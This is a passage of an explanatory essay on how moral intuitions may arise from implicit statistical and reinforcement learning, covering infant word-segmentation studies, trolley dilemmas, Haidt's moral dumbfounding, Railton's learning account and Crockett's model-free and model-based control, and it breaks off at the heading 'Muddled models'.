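# Moral intuitions as products of implicit statistical and reinforcement learning

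## What is a moral intuition, and what is implicit learning?

A moral intuition is a moral assessment that comes to mind without conscious steps of reasoning. A man reads that a carer has been taking cash from a patient's purse, and the act strikes him as wrong before he has thought about why. Philosophers use such reactions as evidence for and against moral theories, and psychologists have spent much of this century studying what produces them. One answer is that people learn them, mostly without noticing, through the same general processes by which they learn a language or the layout of a town. The philosopher Peter Railton and the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett have each defended a version of this view. It matters because a learned reaction can reflect both the information and the distortions in the experience behind it. Artificial neural networks also acquire their dispositions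 through training, so similar questions arise about them.

### What counts as an intuition

Much of the recent discussion starts from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's 2001 definition, which Lacewing quotes in *Expert moral intuition and its development*. Haidt defined a moral intuition as "the sudden appearance in consciousness of a moral judgment", together with a feeling of good or bad, and with no awareness of having searched, weighed evidence or drawn a conclusion. He also argued that people mostly reason consciously afterwards, to defend a verdict they have already reached.

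A moral intuition is better defined without reference to feeling. Lacewing himself allows that some of the automatic processes behind moral judgment involve no emotion, and many emotions come without a moral verdict (disgust at an open wound, for example). Intuitions also require some understanding. To be struck by the cruelty of a remark, a listener has to grasp what the speaker meant and how it would affect its target. Lacewing counts this as a kind of cognition, though the listener is grasping social facts about motives and meanings. People can agree on this whether or not they think there are moral truths to perceive.

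An intuition, unlike a guess, seems true to the person who has it and can persist despite arguments against it. Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, points out that an act may still feel wrong even after a person has built a plausible case for it. Someone who guesses that a jar holds four hundred beans, by contrast, has no sense that the number is right and will readily give it up.

Moral intuitions are mostly about particular cases, whereas a considered principle, such as the rule that nobody should punish the innocent, is general, and its holder can state and defend it. The distinction is not sharp, because someone who has lived by a principle for years may come to apply it instantly. That instant verdict is also an intuition, since the definition concerns only how a verdict comes to mind. It does not specify whether the verdict originated in genes, upbringing or past reflection, or whether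 anyone should trust it.

### Learning without being able to say what

Implicit learning means acquiring knowledge or dispositions from experience without being able to state what one has learned. Infants do it when they find the words in speech. Speakers do not reliably pause between words, and no single acoustic cue marks the boundaries in every language. The frequencies of syllables offer a clue, though. In "pretty baby", the syllable "ty" often follows "pre", because the two belong to one word, while "ba" follows "ty" only when a speaker happens to put those words side by side. The relevant quantity is the transitional probability, the chance of hearing syllable Y given that one has just heard X:

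P(Y | X) = frequency of XY / frequency of X

Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, tested whether infants can use how reliably one syllable follows another to find words in speech. They played 24 eight-month-olds two minutes of synthetic speech made of four three-syllable nonsense words, repeated in random order in a monotone without pauses or stress. Within a word, the probability that each syllable would be followed by the next was 1.0. Between words it was 0.33, because any of the three other words could come next. The researchers then repeated single three-syllable strings for as long as the infant kept looking at a blinking light. On average, the infants listened for 7.97 seconds to words from the stream and 8.85 seconds to strings of the same syllables in a new order. Infants in such tests often attend longer to what is new to them.

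In a harder second experiment with another 24 infants, the researchers replaced the scrambled strings with "part-words", which joined the last syllable of one word to the first two of another. The infants had already heard these exact sequences in the stream, but they still listened longer to the part-words (7.60 seconds) than to the words (6.77 seconds).

The gap was under a second, but the finding has held up. Aslin (2017), in *Statistical learning*, refers to dozens of confirmations across senses, domains and species. Part-words had also been rarer than words in the stream, so an infant might have passed by counting whole strings. A follow-up by Aslin, Saffran and Newport (1998), *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, identified transitional probability as the statistic that infants use. The ability also extends beyond language. Aslin and Newport (2012)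 describe an experiment in which infants as young as two months told familiar sequences of visual shapes from new ones. Psychologists call this statistical learning, which means picking up which things go together, and how often, from a sample of cases. The infants receive no instruction, reward or correction.

Adults have comparable knowledge of their own language. English speakers can hear that "She told me the answer" is fine and "She explained me the answer" is wrong, but few can state the rule. Railton uses such judgments as a model for moral intuition. He thinks the sense that a sentence is odd is the conscious result of a large body of knowledge that the speaker cannot inspect.

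The comparison with grammar shows that people can make reliable judgments without knowing what those judgments are based on. It does not show that they learned everything behind those judgments, and linguists who follow Noam Chomsky hold that much of grammar is innate. This is why both defenders and opponents of the view that morality is learned appeal to grammar.

Statistical learning alone also doesn't explain why a moral intuition is for or against an act. A child who only tracked frequencies would learn that crying tends to follow shoving without yet minding it. Reinforcement learning could explain this, because the learner adjusts the value of situations and actions in response to reward and punishment. The learner compares the result of an action with the result it expected, and the difference, called the prediction error, drives the learning. Suppose a boy shoves a playmate to get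 a toy, and the shove brings a scream and a scolding he didn't expect. The result is worse than he expected, so the value of shoving drops, and shoving appeals to him a little less the next time. Once results match expectations, the value stops changing.

The scream and the scolding are teaching signals, meaning anything that marks a response as good or bad for the learner. Pain, approval and the numerical reward in a computer program are other examples. The boy need not do the shoving himself, since on Railton's account much moral learning comes from watching other people. Railton also cites evidence that prediction-error signals in the brain track money and trustworthiness as well as food, so the same mechanism could possibly handle moral matters. So far this is only a possibility, because the infants in the speech experiments were learning syllables, and the evidence on moral learning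 has to come from elsewhere.

### Two dilemmas and two older explanations

Psychologists usually test theories of moral intuition with two cases based on work by the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson.

In Switch, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers on the track ahead. You are standing next to a lever that would send the trolley onto a side track, where it would kill one worker instead. Should you push the lever?

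In Footbridge, the trolley is again about to kill five workers. You are standing beside a very large man on a footbridge over the track. His weight would stop the trolley and yours would not. If you push him off, he will die and the five will live. Should you push him?

Railton reports that in a typical sample, a strong majority answers yes to Switch and no to Footbridge. The difference between the two cases is more reliable than the majority "no" to Footbridge. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over countries, 81% accepted the sacrifice in Switch and 51% in Footbridge. Acceptance was higher for Switch in every country, though the levels varied a good deal. The visitors chose to take part, and the researchers estimate that a third were young, college-educated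 men, so the 51% is a poor estimate of acceptance in whole populations.

A variant called Loop challenges the common explanation of the difference, which is that Footbridge uses a man as a means, while the death in Switch is a side effect. In Loop, the side track curves back to the main line, so the trolley would still reach the five if the one worker's body did not stop it. Pushing the lever therefore also uses him as a means, yet people accepted it in 72% of the answers that Awad and colleagues collected.

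The standard labels for the two answers are "deontological" and "consequentialist". A deontological judgment holds that an act is wrong even though it brings the better outcome, and a consequentialist judgment favours the act with the better outcome. A person can make either judgment without holding the theory of that name. For example, someone may refuse to push because she doubts that a body would stop a trolley. Butterfill's lecture notes, *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement*, describe a stricter usage from the psychologist Bertram Gawronski and colleagues, who call a judgment consequentialist only if researchers have confirmed that it is sensitive to consequences.

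The early dual-process theory contrasted fast emotion with slow reasoning. Greene and colleagues (2001), in *An fMRI investigation of emotional engagement in moral judgment*, proposed that the thought of pushing a man to his death engages emotion in a way that the thought of hitting a switch does not, and that this explains why people judge the two cases differently. In each of two experiments, nine people responded to 60 dilemmas in a brain scanner. Some dilemmas were "personal", like Footbridge, some were "impersonal", like Switch, and some were not moral. Areas that earlier studies had associated with emotion were more active during the personal dilemmas. People also took longer to approve a personal harm than to reject it, which Greene and colleagues had predicted because they assumed that people who approve must work against an emotional response. Greene and colleagues (2004), in *The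 neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*, added that difficult personal dilemmas also involve areas associated with abstract reasoning and control. Butterfill cites later experiments in which a second mental task slowed only consequentialist answers, and in which time pressure made such answers rarer, at least when killing would save relatively few people. These results are fair evidence for two processes, but weaker evidence that one is emotion and the other reason. Butterfill prefers a simpler theory on which the processes differ in speed and in what triggers them, and which leaves their nature to be discovered.

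The rival nativist hypothesis is that people have an innate moral grammar. Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, models moral judgment on Chomsky's account of language and treats ordinary people as intuitive lawyers who apply rules they cannot state. He explains the trolley verdicts with two such rules. One forbids intentional battery, which means deliberately touching someone without consent. The other is the principle of double effect, which can permit a harm that a person foresees as a side effect of a good aim but does not intend as a means. Pushing the man is a battery that serves as the means of rescue, whereas the death in Switch is a side effect. Mikhail argues for innateness from the "poverty of the moral stimulus", the claim that children end up with subtler distinctions than their experience could have taught them. He claims only "at least modest support" for an innate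 moral faculty.

That argument depends on how much children can learn from limited experience, and the experiments on infants count against it. If infants can pick out the words in a stream of speech after hearing two minutes of syllables, researchers cannot assume that experience is too limited to teach children moral rules. Prinz (2007), in *Is morality innate*, accepts that people everywhere have moral rules but finds the evidence for an innate faculty unpersuasive. Railton adds that a child with an inborn ban on battery would still have to learn which movements are attacks and which are accidents, so much of the child's judgment would depend on learning. He concedes that every learner needs some unlearned starting point, so the dispute is over how specific the inborn part is. The common ordering of the trolley cases does not settle this dispute. Awad and colleagues take the ordering as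 a sign of basic cognitive processes, but learning could also produce it, since shoving hurts people in all 42 countries.

### Four claims that often run together

To say that people learn their intuitions can sound like praise. Railton calls learning "a success term", and in one ordinary sense he is right, because nobody can learn that seven is an even number. This makes it easy to slide between claims that need separate support:

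1. People acquire their moral intuitions from experience.
2. One particular mechanism, such as reinforcement learning, does most of the work.
3. The learning goes well by its own standard.
4. The intuitions that result are morally right.

A girl who feels that jumping a queue is wrong very probably learned this from experience, but she may have been scolded for it, copied her parents, worked out a rule from a few examples, or been told it was wrong. To find out which, researchers need an experiment in which these ways of learning lead to different judgments.

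The standard for learning well depends on the mechanism. Statistical learning goes well when the learner's expectations match the frequencies in the world, and reinforcement learning when the learner's choices bring more reward. Either mechanism can work perfectly on an unrepresentative sample. Railton sees this as an unavoidable problem for his own view, since each child is born into one family at one place in society and learns from what is visible there. He cites evidence that implicit bias is not fully established until about the age of six, that it tends to favour higher-status groups, and that members of a stigmatized group often share the negative stereotypes about it. Railton attributes this to skewed experience. One could also say that these children have learned quite accurately who ranks above whom in their society, but that this doesn't make their attitudes fair.

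So showing that a moral intuition came from good learning does not show that it is true. Greene and colleagues acknowledged this in 2001 when they described their conclusion as "descriptive rather than prescriptive". A vindication is an argument that the way a belief was formed gives some reason to trust it, and it needs a moral premise as well as a psychological one. Railton tries to keep the moral premise modest by relying on features that he thinks a wide range of moral theories share, including impartiality, consistency and a direct concern with harm and benefit, rather than on one theory. He then asks whether ordinary learning can produce evaluations with those features. Someone who thinks that morality requires more than this could accept his whole account of learning and still doubt the intuitions.

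## Why does Railton hold that intuitions come from a capable learner?

Railton developed his view of moral intuition in reply to a less flattering one. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argued that people usually reach a moral verdict first and reason about it afterwards. Most psychologists who studied moral judgment had assumed that the reasoning produces the verdict.

### Haidt's social intuitionist model

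Haidt called his alternative the social intuitionist model. It is "intuitionist" because he thought moral judgments generally come from quick, automatic evaluations, and "social" because he thought people reason about morality mostly to influence others and change their minds mostly because of others.

Suppose a woman hears that a colleague has been reading his daughter's diary, and it immediately strikes her as wrong. When a friend asks why, she looks only for reasons that support her judgment. This is rationalization, since the reasons she finds did not produce the judgment. They may still influence her friend, mainly by triggering a new intuition in him, and her disapproval may influence him even if she gives no reasons. Haidt allowed that people sometimes reason their way to a verdict against their first reaction, or come to react differently after imagining themselves in someone else's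 position, but he expected both to happen less often.

He gave four reasons for doubting that moral judgments come mainly from reasoning. Psychologists had found quick, automatic processes behind many other social judgments. People tend to reason like lawyers defending a client. They readily make up explanations for their own behaviour when they cannot observe its real causes. And moral conduct correlates more strongly with moral emotion than with skill at moral reasoning.

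All of this concerns where moral judgments come from. The judgments may still be good, just as a lawyer who argues for only one side may have an innocent client. But Haidt's most famous example seemed to show that people cling to moral feelings that have no basis.

### Julie and Mark

Julie and Mark are brother and sister, travelling together in France on vacation from college. One night, alone in a cabin near the beach, they decide to have sex. She is already taking the pill, and he uses a condom too. They enjoy it but decide not to do it again, and they keep the night a secret, which makes them feel closer. Was it OK?

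Haidt and two colleagues put this story to people in 2000, using an interviewer to answer their objections. If participants worried about inbreeding, the interviewer pointed to the contraception, and if they worried about emotional damage, the interviewer replied that there had been none. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, report that 20% of participants approved at the start and 32% at the end. The other 68% still condemned the siblings, and Haidt writes that many people eventually say something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". He named this state moral dumbfounding.

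The finding became famous despite little evidence. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) point out in *Searching for moral dumbfounding* that the original study never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and that nobody had directly repeated it.

Royzman and colleagues suspected that the participants had a good reason all along, which was that they didn't believe the happy ending. They asked 24 students to rate how believable they found various parts of the story. The students mostly accepted that the siblings would keep their secret, but they tended to doubt that the sex would be harmless. In a second study, the researchers steered participants with such doubts into showing all the usual signs of dumbfounding, which the participants later took back. Once an interviewer has insisted that nobody got hurt, a participant who brings up harm again risks looking slow or rude.

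When Royzman and colleagues took account of participants' moral standards and beliefs about harm in their third study, their estimate of dumbfounding fell to about zero. In *Moral Dumbfounding*, Butterfill quotes one of the figures behind this estimate: of 14 participants who had no supporting reasons, three disapproved of the siblings.

McHugh and colleagues think this method excludes too many people. In *Reasons or Rationalisations* (2019), they argue that a participant who endorses a reason when a researcher offers it may not have based her judgment on it. They therefore excluded only participants who had also volunteered the reason themselves, and they still found some dumbfounding. In the last experiments of their 2017 paper, the dumbfounding rate was between 16% and 32%, depending on the version of the task and on whether they counted bare declarations that the act is "just wrong".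 *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023) reports that people can become less likely to give reasons when they have a second mental task. So at least some people who give no reasons might have found one if they had been less distracted.

Dumbfounding probably does occur, but much less often than the original figure of 68%. A person who cannot give a reason may still know something relevant, just as English speakers can reject an ungrammatical sentence without being able to state the rule.

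### Feelings that learn

In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, Railton (2014) agrees with Haidt that moral judgment often begins with a feeling, but disagrees about what feelings are. Psychologists and experimental philosophers had traced moral intuitions to automatic, "button-pushing" responses of the affective system, the parts of the brain that produce feelings such as liking, fear and unease. Railton answers that neuroscientists increasingly describe this system as a flexible learner that evaluates a person's options and revises those evaluations with experience.

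Haidt and Railton both draw on David Hume. Royzman and colleagues connect Haidt's view with Hume's claim that moral judgments arise from feeling and are not deduced from principles. Railton's 2017 paper starts instead from Hume's account of belief. Hume thought that people automatically expect past patterns to continue and hold these expectations as feelings of varying strength. When an expectation fails, the feeling weakens. On this view, a feeling can be a kind of prediction that experience can correct.

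The simplest version of such learning is a single line of arithmetic:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward received − reward expected)

The part in brackets is the prediction error. The learning rate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one error moves the estimate. Suppose Dana relies on a colleague's promises and values them at 0.9, where 1 would mean that he always keeps them. He breaks one, which counts as 0, so the prediction error is −0.9. Her estimate drops to 0.81 if the learning rate is 0.1, and to 0.45 if it is 0.5.

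The better rate depends on how stable the colleague's behaviour is. If he has been steady for ten years, one lapse is probably bad luck, and Dana should change her estimate very little. If he has just started a stressful new job, the lapse may be the first sign that he has changed, and his behaviour last year is a poor guide. A good learner therefore also has to estimate how quickly its world is changing, and learn faster when the world changes faster.

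A capable learner has to track risk as well as average value. For example, a compliment might always bring a little pleasure, worth 1. A teasing joke might bring pleasure worth 4 nine times out of ten, but hurt someone one time in ten, with a value of −26. The joke's average value is also 1 (0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 26). Someone who had learned only the averages would feel the same about both remarks, while someone who had also learned the spread might feel a twinge of unease before telling the joke.

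Railton thinks that the affective system does all of this, mostly without our noticing. We are aware only of the result, a sense that an option is good or bad, or that something about it is off. Blumenthal-Barby reports in *In Defense of Intuition* that Railton made the same point in a 2016 lecture.

### The evidence from neuroscience and foraging

The best-known evidence for this picture comes from recordings in monkeys of single neurons that release the chemical dopamine, which Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described in 1997. These neurons fired when a monkey received an unexpected squirt of juice. After the monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, they fired at the signal and no longer at the juice. If the signal came and the juice did not, their firing dropped when the juice was due. The firing therefore matched the prediction error in the formula above,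 not the amount of juice.

In 2007, Timothy Behrens and colleagues had people in a brain scanner choose repeatedly between two options for money. The odds stayed the same during one stretch and kept reversing during another. The researchers used these choices to work out each participant's learning rate, which is how much weight they gave to the latest result, and found that people learned faster when the odds were unstable. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex tracked how changeable the odds were. In the same year, Philippe Tobler and colleagues, also using brain scans, found signals for the expected value of a reward that were distinct from signals for its uncertainty.

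Railton also cites evidence that animals can use such learning well. In 1974 John Krebs, John Ryan and Eric Charnov watched chickadees hunt for hidden food in several patches, and measured how long a bird kept searching a patch after its last find. A bird gets the most food by leaving a patch once it could do better elsewhere, which means giving up sooner where food is plentiful overall, and the chickadees did roughly this.

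Railton also describes experiments in which rats appear to do something more like imagination. Researchers recorded the brain cells that represent a rat's position in a maze. When a rat reached an important fork, activity in these cells briefly traced each of the paths ahead. While the rats rested, the activity traced routes they had already taken, but also shortcuts they had never tried. Railton takes this to show that an animal can prepare for situations it has not met, and he thinks that people do the same with the social world.

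These studies are good evidence that brains learn value and uncertainty, and that they do it better than the phrase "button-pushing" suggests, but they are much weaker evidence about morality. The rewards were juice, money and food, which arrive quickly and are easy to measure, and it is not obvious what the equivalent reward is when someone keeps a promise. The studies also don't show what the monkeys or chickadees felt, so the step from a prediction error to a conscious sense of wrongness is Railton's own. He also refers readers to psychologists who doubt that minds come as close to ideal learning as researchers in this tradition suppose.

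### The attorney

Railton tells a story about a defence attorney to show what such learning might feel like to the learner. Greene (2017) retells it in *The rat-a-gorical imperative* as part of a friendly criticism.

The attorney is in the middle of a murder trial. She has presented strong evidence in her usual careful, detached style, and by any explicit standard she should be winning, but she senses that she is not reaching the jury. The feeling grows, though at first she can hardly explain it. Eventually she concludes that the jurors find her manner cold and condescending, and that she has to speak from the heart instead. She looks at each juror in turn, tells them what she believes, and wins the case.

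In Railton's terms, the attorney has spent years learning how people look when an argument is persuading them. These jurors do not look that way, so she keeps getting small prediction errors. She couldn't list the signs (perhaps one juror has stopped taking notes, or two no longer meet her eye), but together they lower the value she attaches to carrying on as before. She consciously experiences this as unease.

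Unlike a reflex, her intuition also builds up over time, and it goes against her strongest professional habit. Greene describes an extended dialogue between her conscious reasoning and her gut feelings, and she needs both to reach the new strategy. Haidt's model allows for such a case, but only as one of the less common routes to a judgment. Railton treats it as a fair picture of intuition working well.

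The attorney is fictional, so her success is not evidence. Railton could as easily have written about a lawyer who mistook a jury's tiredness for hostility, abandoned a winning argument and lost. Greene points to a real parallel in chess, where experienced players simply see certain moves as good and do not consider the bad moves that tempt weaker players. But a chess player soon finds out whether a move was bad, while a trial lawyer gets one verdict after weeks of decisions and rarely learns which of them mattered. She does get constant feedback from the jurors' faces, so she could well become good at telling whether people are listening, but she would find it harder to learn which kind of speech wins cases.

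Her feeling was also mainly about persuasion, although Greene calls the result a moral victory as well as a legal one. To support his view of moral intuition, Railton needs a case in which someone feels that an act is wrong, and he uses the case of Julie and Mark.

### Were the siblings playing Russian roulette?

In Haidt's story, everything turns out well for the siblings, Julie and Mark. According to Greene, Railton replies that they were playing Russian roulette with their relationship. With one bullet in six chambers, a player survives five times out of six, but surviving does not make the game sensible. Julie and Mark likewise could have ended up ashamed, jealous or estranged, and they could not have known beforehand that they would avoid this. People who condemn them may be responding to that risk even if they cannot put it into words.

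One strength of this reply is that it does not depend on anyone doubting the story. Haidt stipulated that no harm came of the night, but not that there had been no risk of harm, so a participant can accept the happy ending and still think the siblings behaved recklessly. The interviewer's answer that nobody got hurt does not address that objection.

Royzman and colleagues' results give Railton some support, since they show that people do have harm to the siblings in mind. But they also make his theory less necessary. If participants can say that they expect the relationship to suffer, and stop only because an interviewer has ruled that answer out, then they have an ordinary reason they can state. Royzman and colleagues draw this conclusion, and take their results to favour the rationalist models that Haidt attacked. Railton's theory is most useful for the smaller group who condemn the siblings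 and really cannot explain why.

Suppose instead that Julie and Mark knew for certain that nothing bad could follow. If people still condemned them, Railton could say that a learned feeling can persist even when people know there is no danger, just as a visitor who trusts a glass floor may still be afraid to step onto it. That would explain the condemnation but would no longer justify it, because the feeling would be a response to a danger that is absent in this case.

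The third study by Royzman and colleagues comes closest to this test. Few of the participants left without supporting reasons condemned the siblings, as Railton would hope. However, the researchers counted people's moral standards as reasons, along with their beliefs about harm. Someone who expects no harm but thinks incest is wrong in itself therefore did not count as lacking reasons, and these are the people whose judgments would challenge Railton's view.

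There may also be a limit to how much a storyteller can stipulate. The philosophers Kronqvist and Elgabsi argue that participants already have to adopt an abstract and unfamiliar view of family and sex to judge Haidt's bare story, which leaves them "conceptually confounded rather than dumbfounded". A story in which sex between siblings carries no risk at all would be even stranger, and it would be hard to know what people were judging.

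The amount of risk also doesn't seem to explain the reaction. If Julie and Mark had spent their vacation climbing a dangerous mountain, they would have risked losing each other altogether. Some people would call that foolish, but few would call it immoral. In the 2019 paper, McHugh and colleagues found that few people who appeal to harm in the sibling case apply the same reason consistently in other situations. Railton might answer that people are judging what the decision reveals about the siblings, as he has argued about trolley cases. Uhlmann and Zhu provide some support for this answer. They found that people were less likely to become dumbfounded when they had to justify a judgment about a person who did something harmless but offensive than a judgment about the act.

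The most serious difficulty is explaining where the feeling could have come from. Hardly anyone has seen what happens to siblings who have sex, but nearly everyone has encountered the taboo through jokes, grimaces and shocked silences. A child who learned only from those reactions would develop the same strong feeling whether or not incest was dangerous. Railton can reply that people know plenty about siblings and about what sex does to friendships, and can combine this knowledge to imagine an outcome they have never seen, much as a rat's brain can trace a path it has never run. Both explanations are possible, and they lead to the same verdict on Julie and Mark. To tell them apart, researchers would need people who know about families and sex but have never encountered the taboo, and such people are hard to find.

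### How much support an intuition gets

Railton's conclusion is fairly modest. Greene sums it up as the claim that moral intuitions are smarter than many researchers have thought, because they reflect what people have learned from experience. Blumenthal-Barby reports that in his lecture Railton told philosophers to probe intuitions, for example by varying a case to see what a reaction depends on, rather than accept them blindly or use them for quick answers.

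The support an intuition provides is therefore defeasible, meaning that further information can cancel it. The attorney has some reason to trust her sense that she is losing the jury, but she would have much less if she learned that the courtroom heating had failed and the jurors were simply cold.

The initial support depends on the person's concepts as well as her experience, because people attach value to situations according to how they classify them. An office worker in the 1950s who has no concept of sexual harassment might think of a manager's unwanted advances as flirting. When the advances lead to misery, she may come to feel slightly worse about flirting in general. However well her learning works, she will not develop a clear sense that the manager is doing something wrong, because she has not separated his behaviour from harmless flirting. Railton argues in the 2017 paper, however,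 that moral learning can produce new moral concepts as well as new evaluations, and that this can change a society within one lifetime.

Greene accepts most of this account of how intuitions form, but he argues that people can learn a response flexibly and still be unable to change it when they have to decide. Someone on the footbridge who decides to push the man, for example, cannot stop herself from feeling horror at the thought.

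## How do Pavlovian, model-free and model-based control work?

Someone who decides to push could still feel the horror that Greene describes if the brain stores the results of past learning and uses them without checking whether they fit the present case. Computer scientists have built learning programs that work this way, and others that plan ahead. Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, uses both kinds, along with a third, more reflexive kind, to explain moral judgments.

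In model-free control, a learner stores a value for each action based on past reward and chooses by those values, without looking ahead to outcomes. In model-based control, the learner uses an internal model of the world to work out the likely outcomes of each action. Pavlovian control is a built-in tendency to approach stimuli that signal reward and withdraw from those that signal harm.

### Storing a value

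The prediction-error formula that updated Dana's trust in her colleague also works for actions, with the action's old value as the expected reward. It produces a cached value, a single number or feeling that the learner stores for an action in a situation. For the boy who shoves a playmate to get a toy, suppose every shove brings a punishment worth −10, his learning rate is 0.2, and the value of shoving starts at 0. The first punishment moves the value a fifth of the way to −10, to −2. The second moves it a fifth of the remaining distance, to −3.6, and after ten shoves it is about −8.9.

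The boy doesn't have to remember any of the ten punishments. When he next wants a toy, he only has to compare the value of shoving with the values of his other options, which takes little effort. But the value of shoving contains no information about why shoving was bad. It would be the same whether the punishment was a scolding or a bruised hand.

On its own, the formula only handles rewards that come straight after an action. Temporal-difference learning extends it to chains of actions by counting the value of the next action as if it were part of the reward:

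new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + value of next action − old value)

Suppose the boy always raises his arms before he shoves. Nobody punishes him for raising his arms, and the first time he does it, shoving still has a value of 0, so the value of raising his arms doesn't change. The second time, shoving has a value of −2, and the value of raising his arms drops to −0.4. The third time, it drops to −1.04. The negative value spreads backwards from the shove to the action before it, until the boy feels reluctant as soon as he raises his arms. The same process can explain why the dopamine neurons of Schultz's monkeys came to fire at the signal that preceded the juice.

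People also recoil from acts they have never tried, such as stabbing someone. Crockett suggests that they may have acquired cached values for these acts by watching what happened to others, or by imagining the act and its results and learning from this much as they would from real experience. A class of algorithms called Dyna uses the second method.

### Working out what will happen

A model-based learner calculates the value of an action when it has to decide:

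value of an action = sum over possible outcomes of (probability × value of outcome)

Suppose the boy thinks a shove has a 90% chance of ending in a scolding, worth −12 to him, and a 10% chance of winning him the toy, worth 8. The value of shoving is then 0.9 × (−12) + 0.1 × 8 = −10. If he hears that a new teacher rarely looks up from her desk, he might lower the chance of a scolding to 20% and raise the chance of winning the toy to 80%. The value becomes 0.2 × (−12) + 0.8 × 8 = +4, so he can change his mind at once, without having shoved anybody.

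A model-free boy has to learn about the change by shoving. Suppose, for simplicity, that every shove now brings exactly +4. His cached value rises from −8.9 to −6.3, −4.3, −2.6, −1.3 and −0.2 over the first five shoves, and becomes positive (0.6) only after the sixth.

In practice he would take much longer, because he now avoids shoving and so rarely gets the experience that would correct him. Crockett notes that models of choice turn values into probabilities with a "softmax" function:

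probability of action A = exp(β × value of A) / sum over all actions of exp(β × value of that action)

Here β sets how consistently the learner chooses the best option. If β is 1 and the boy's only alternative to shoving is worth 0, he will shove about once in 7,500 opportunities. A strong learned aversion can therefore outlast its cause by years, unless the learner sees other people do the act or imagines doing it.

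Planning also has drawbacks. With three options at each step, a learner who looks ten steps ahead has 59,049 sequences to compare. Planning also depends on an accurate model, so if the boy is wrong about the new teacher, he can choose badly. Nor does planning have to be moral, since the boy can weigh the toy against a scolding without considering the playmate.

### Withdrawal and pruning

Pavlovian control is less flexible than model-free control. People can learn which things signal harm, but their response to the signal is fixed. For example, a beginner on a steep ski slope leans back, away from the drop, even after her instructor has explained that leaning forward gives her more control. Through model-free learning, she could gradually acquire the habit of leaning forward, because this kind of learning can attach a high value to any action that is rewarded, but the Pavlovian response would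 still pull her back.

Crockett describes one such response as a general suppression of action. Holding still is often sensible when some of the available actions might end badly.

The same response may interfere with planning. A planner searches a decision tree, in which each branch is a sequence of actions and outcomes. On Crockett's account, following a branch is a kind of internal action, so an unpleasant prediction can suppress it. The planner then stops searching that branch at the first bad outcome and ignores any later ones. This is called pruning, and Crockett draws on a 2012 study by Quentin Huys and colleagues for the idea that people keep pruning even when it makes them miss out on a reward.

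A woman has insulted an old friend and is wondering whether to apologize. Apologizing would mean a painful half hour, worth −7, followed by years of renewed friendship, worth 30, for a total of 23. But each time she imagines the first minute of the conversation, she starts thinking about something else, so she never counts the 30. Crockett uses this kind of pruning to explain why people judge harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect.

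### The rat that keeps pressing

Psychologists can use a devaluation test to distinguish looking ahead from acting on stored values. They train a hungry rat in a box to press a lever for food. Then they take the rat out, feed it until it loses interest in food, and put it back. Under some conditions, the rat immediately starts pressing the lever again.

A cached value explains why a rat would still press a lever for food after eating its fill. The rat has not pressed the lever since it became full, so it has had no chance to learn that pressing now produces something it doesn't want. A model-based rat would predict the food, notice that it isn't hungry, and leave the lever alone. Rats behave more like this under other conditions, which suggests that they can use both model-free and model-based control.

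*Exploring Habits in Anorexia Nervosa* describes a version for people, the "slips of action" task. Participants learn which response to each cue earns points. They then hear that some outcomes will lose them points, and researchers count how often they still make the responses that lead to those outcomes.

The test shows whether behaviour depends on the current worth of an outcome, but it says less about what an animal has stored. A rat that keeps pressing might have a high cached value for the lever, or it might just repeat whatever it usually does in that box. A rat that stops might not be planning either. It could be using a successor representation, which stores how often each later situation tends to follow from the present one:

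value of a situation = sum over later situations of (expected visits × reward there)

Suppose a man's usual walk takes him past a bakery. If he hears that the bakery has become terrible, the walk immediately loses its appeal, because he has stored that it leads there. But if the council reroutes the path away from the bakery, his stored prediction is out of date, and the walk's value won't change until he walks the new path or rethinks the route. In two experiments, people similarly adjusted more easily to changes in rewards than to changes in which events followed which. Devaluation is a change in reward, so a rat that stored predictions of this kind would pass a devaluation test without planning. This makes a simple division between habit and planning harder to defend.

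### The two-step task

In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task that tests for both model-based and model-free control on every round. As an analogy, suppose the red bus usually goes to the harbour and the blue bus to the market, but on three days in ten they swap destinations. You take the red bus on a swap day, end up at the market by accident, and have an excellent lunch. Someone using model-based control who wants to go back to the market will take the blue bus the next day, because it usually goes there. Someone using model-free control repeats whatever turned out well, and so will take the red bus again.

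In the experiment, 17 people first chose between two Tibetan characters. Each character led to one pair of options 70% of the time and to a different pair 30% of the time. Participants then chose an option from the pair they reached, and either won money or did not. The chance of winning drifted slowly and separately for each of the four final options, so there was always something new to learn over the 201 rounds.

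A pure version of each strategy changes the first choice on the next round as follows:

| What happened last round | Model-free learner tends to | Model-based learner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Usual pair, won | repeat | repeat |
| Usual pair, did not win | switch | switch |
| Unusual pair, won | repeat | switch |
| Unusual pair, did not win | switch | repeat |

Model-free control therefore appears as an effect of winning, whatever the transition, while model-based control appears as an interaction in which an unusual transition reverses that effect.

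Daw and colleagues found both. Winning had a positive effect in 14 of the 17 people and the interaction was positive in 10, including 7 who showed both. The researchers then fitted a model in which people act on a weighted mixture:

value = w × model-based value + (1 − w) × model-free value

The median w was 0.39, which put somewhat more weight on cached values than on planning.

The brain scans were more surprising, because neuroscientists had linked prediction errors in the ventral striatum, an area deep in the brain, to model-free learning. A purely model-free signal would have ignored the difference between usual and unusual transitions, even in people who planned. The measured signal instead reflected both model-free and model-based values, and it reflected model-based values more strongly in people whose choices did too. Daw and colleagues wrote that their results "challenge the notion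 of a separate model-free learner". They suggested that model-based planning might help train the cached values, so that a person could later respond quickly using the results of earlier planning without repeating it.

### Muddled models

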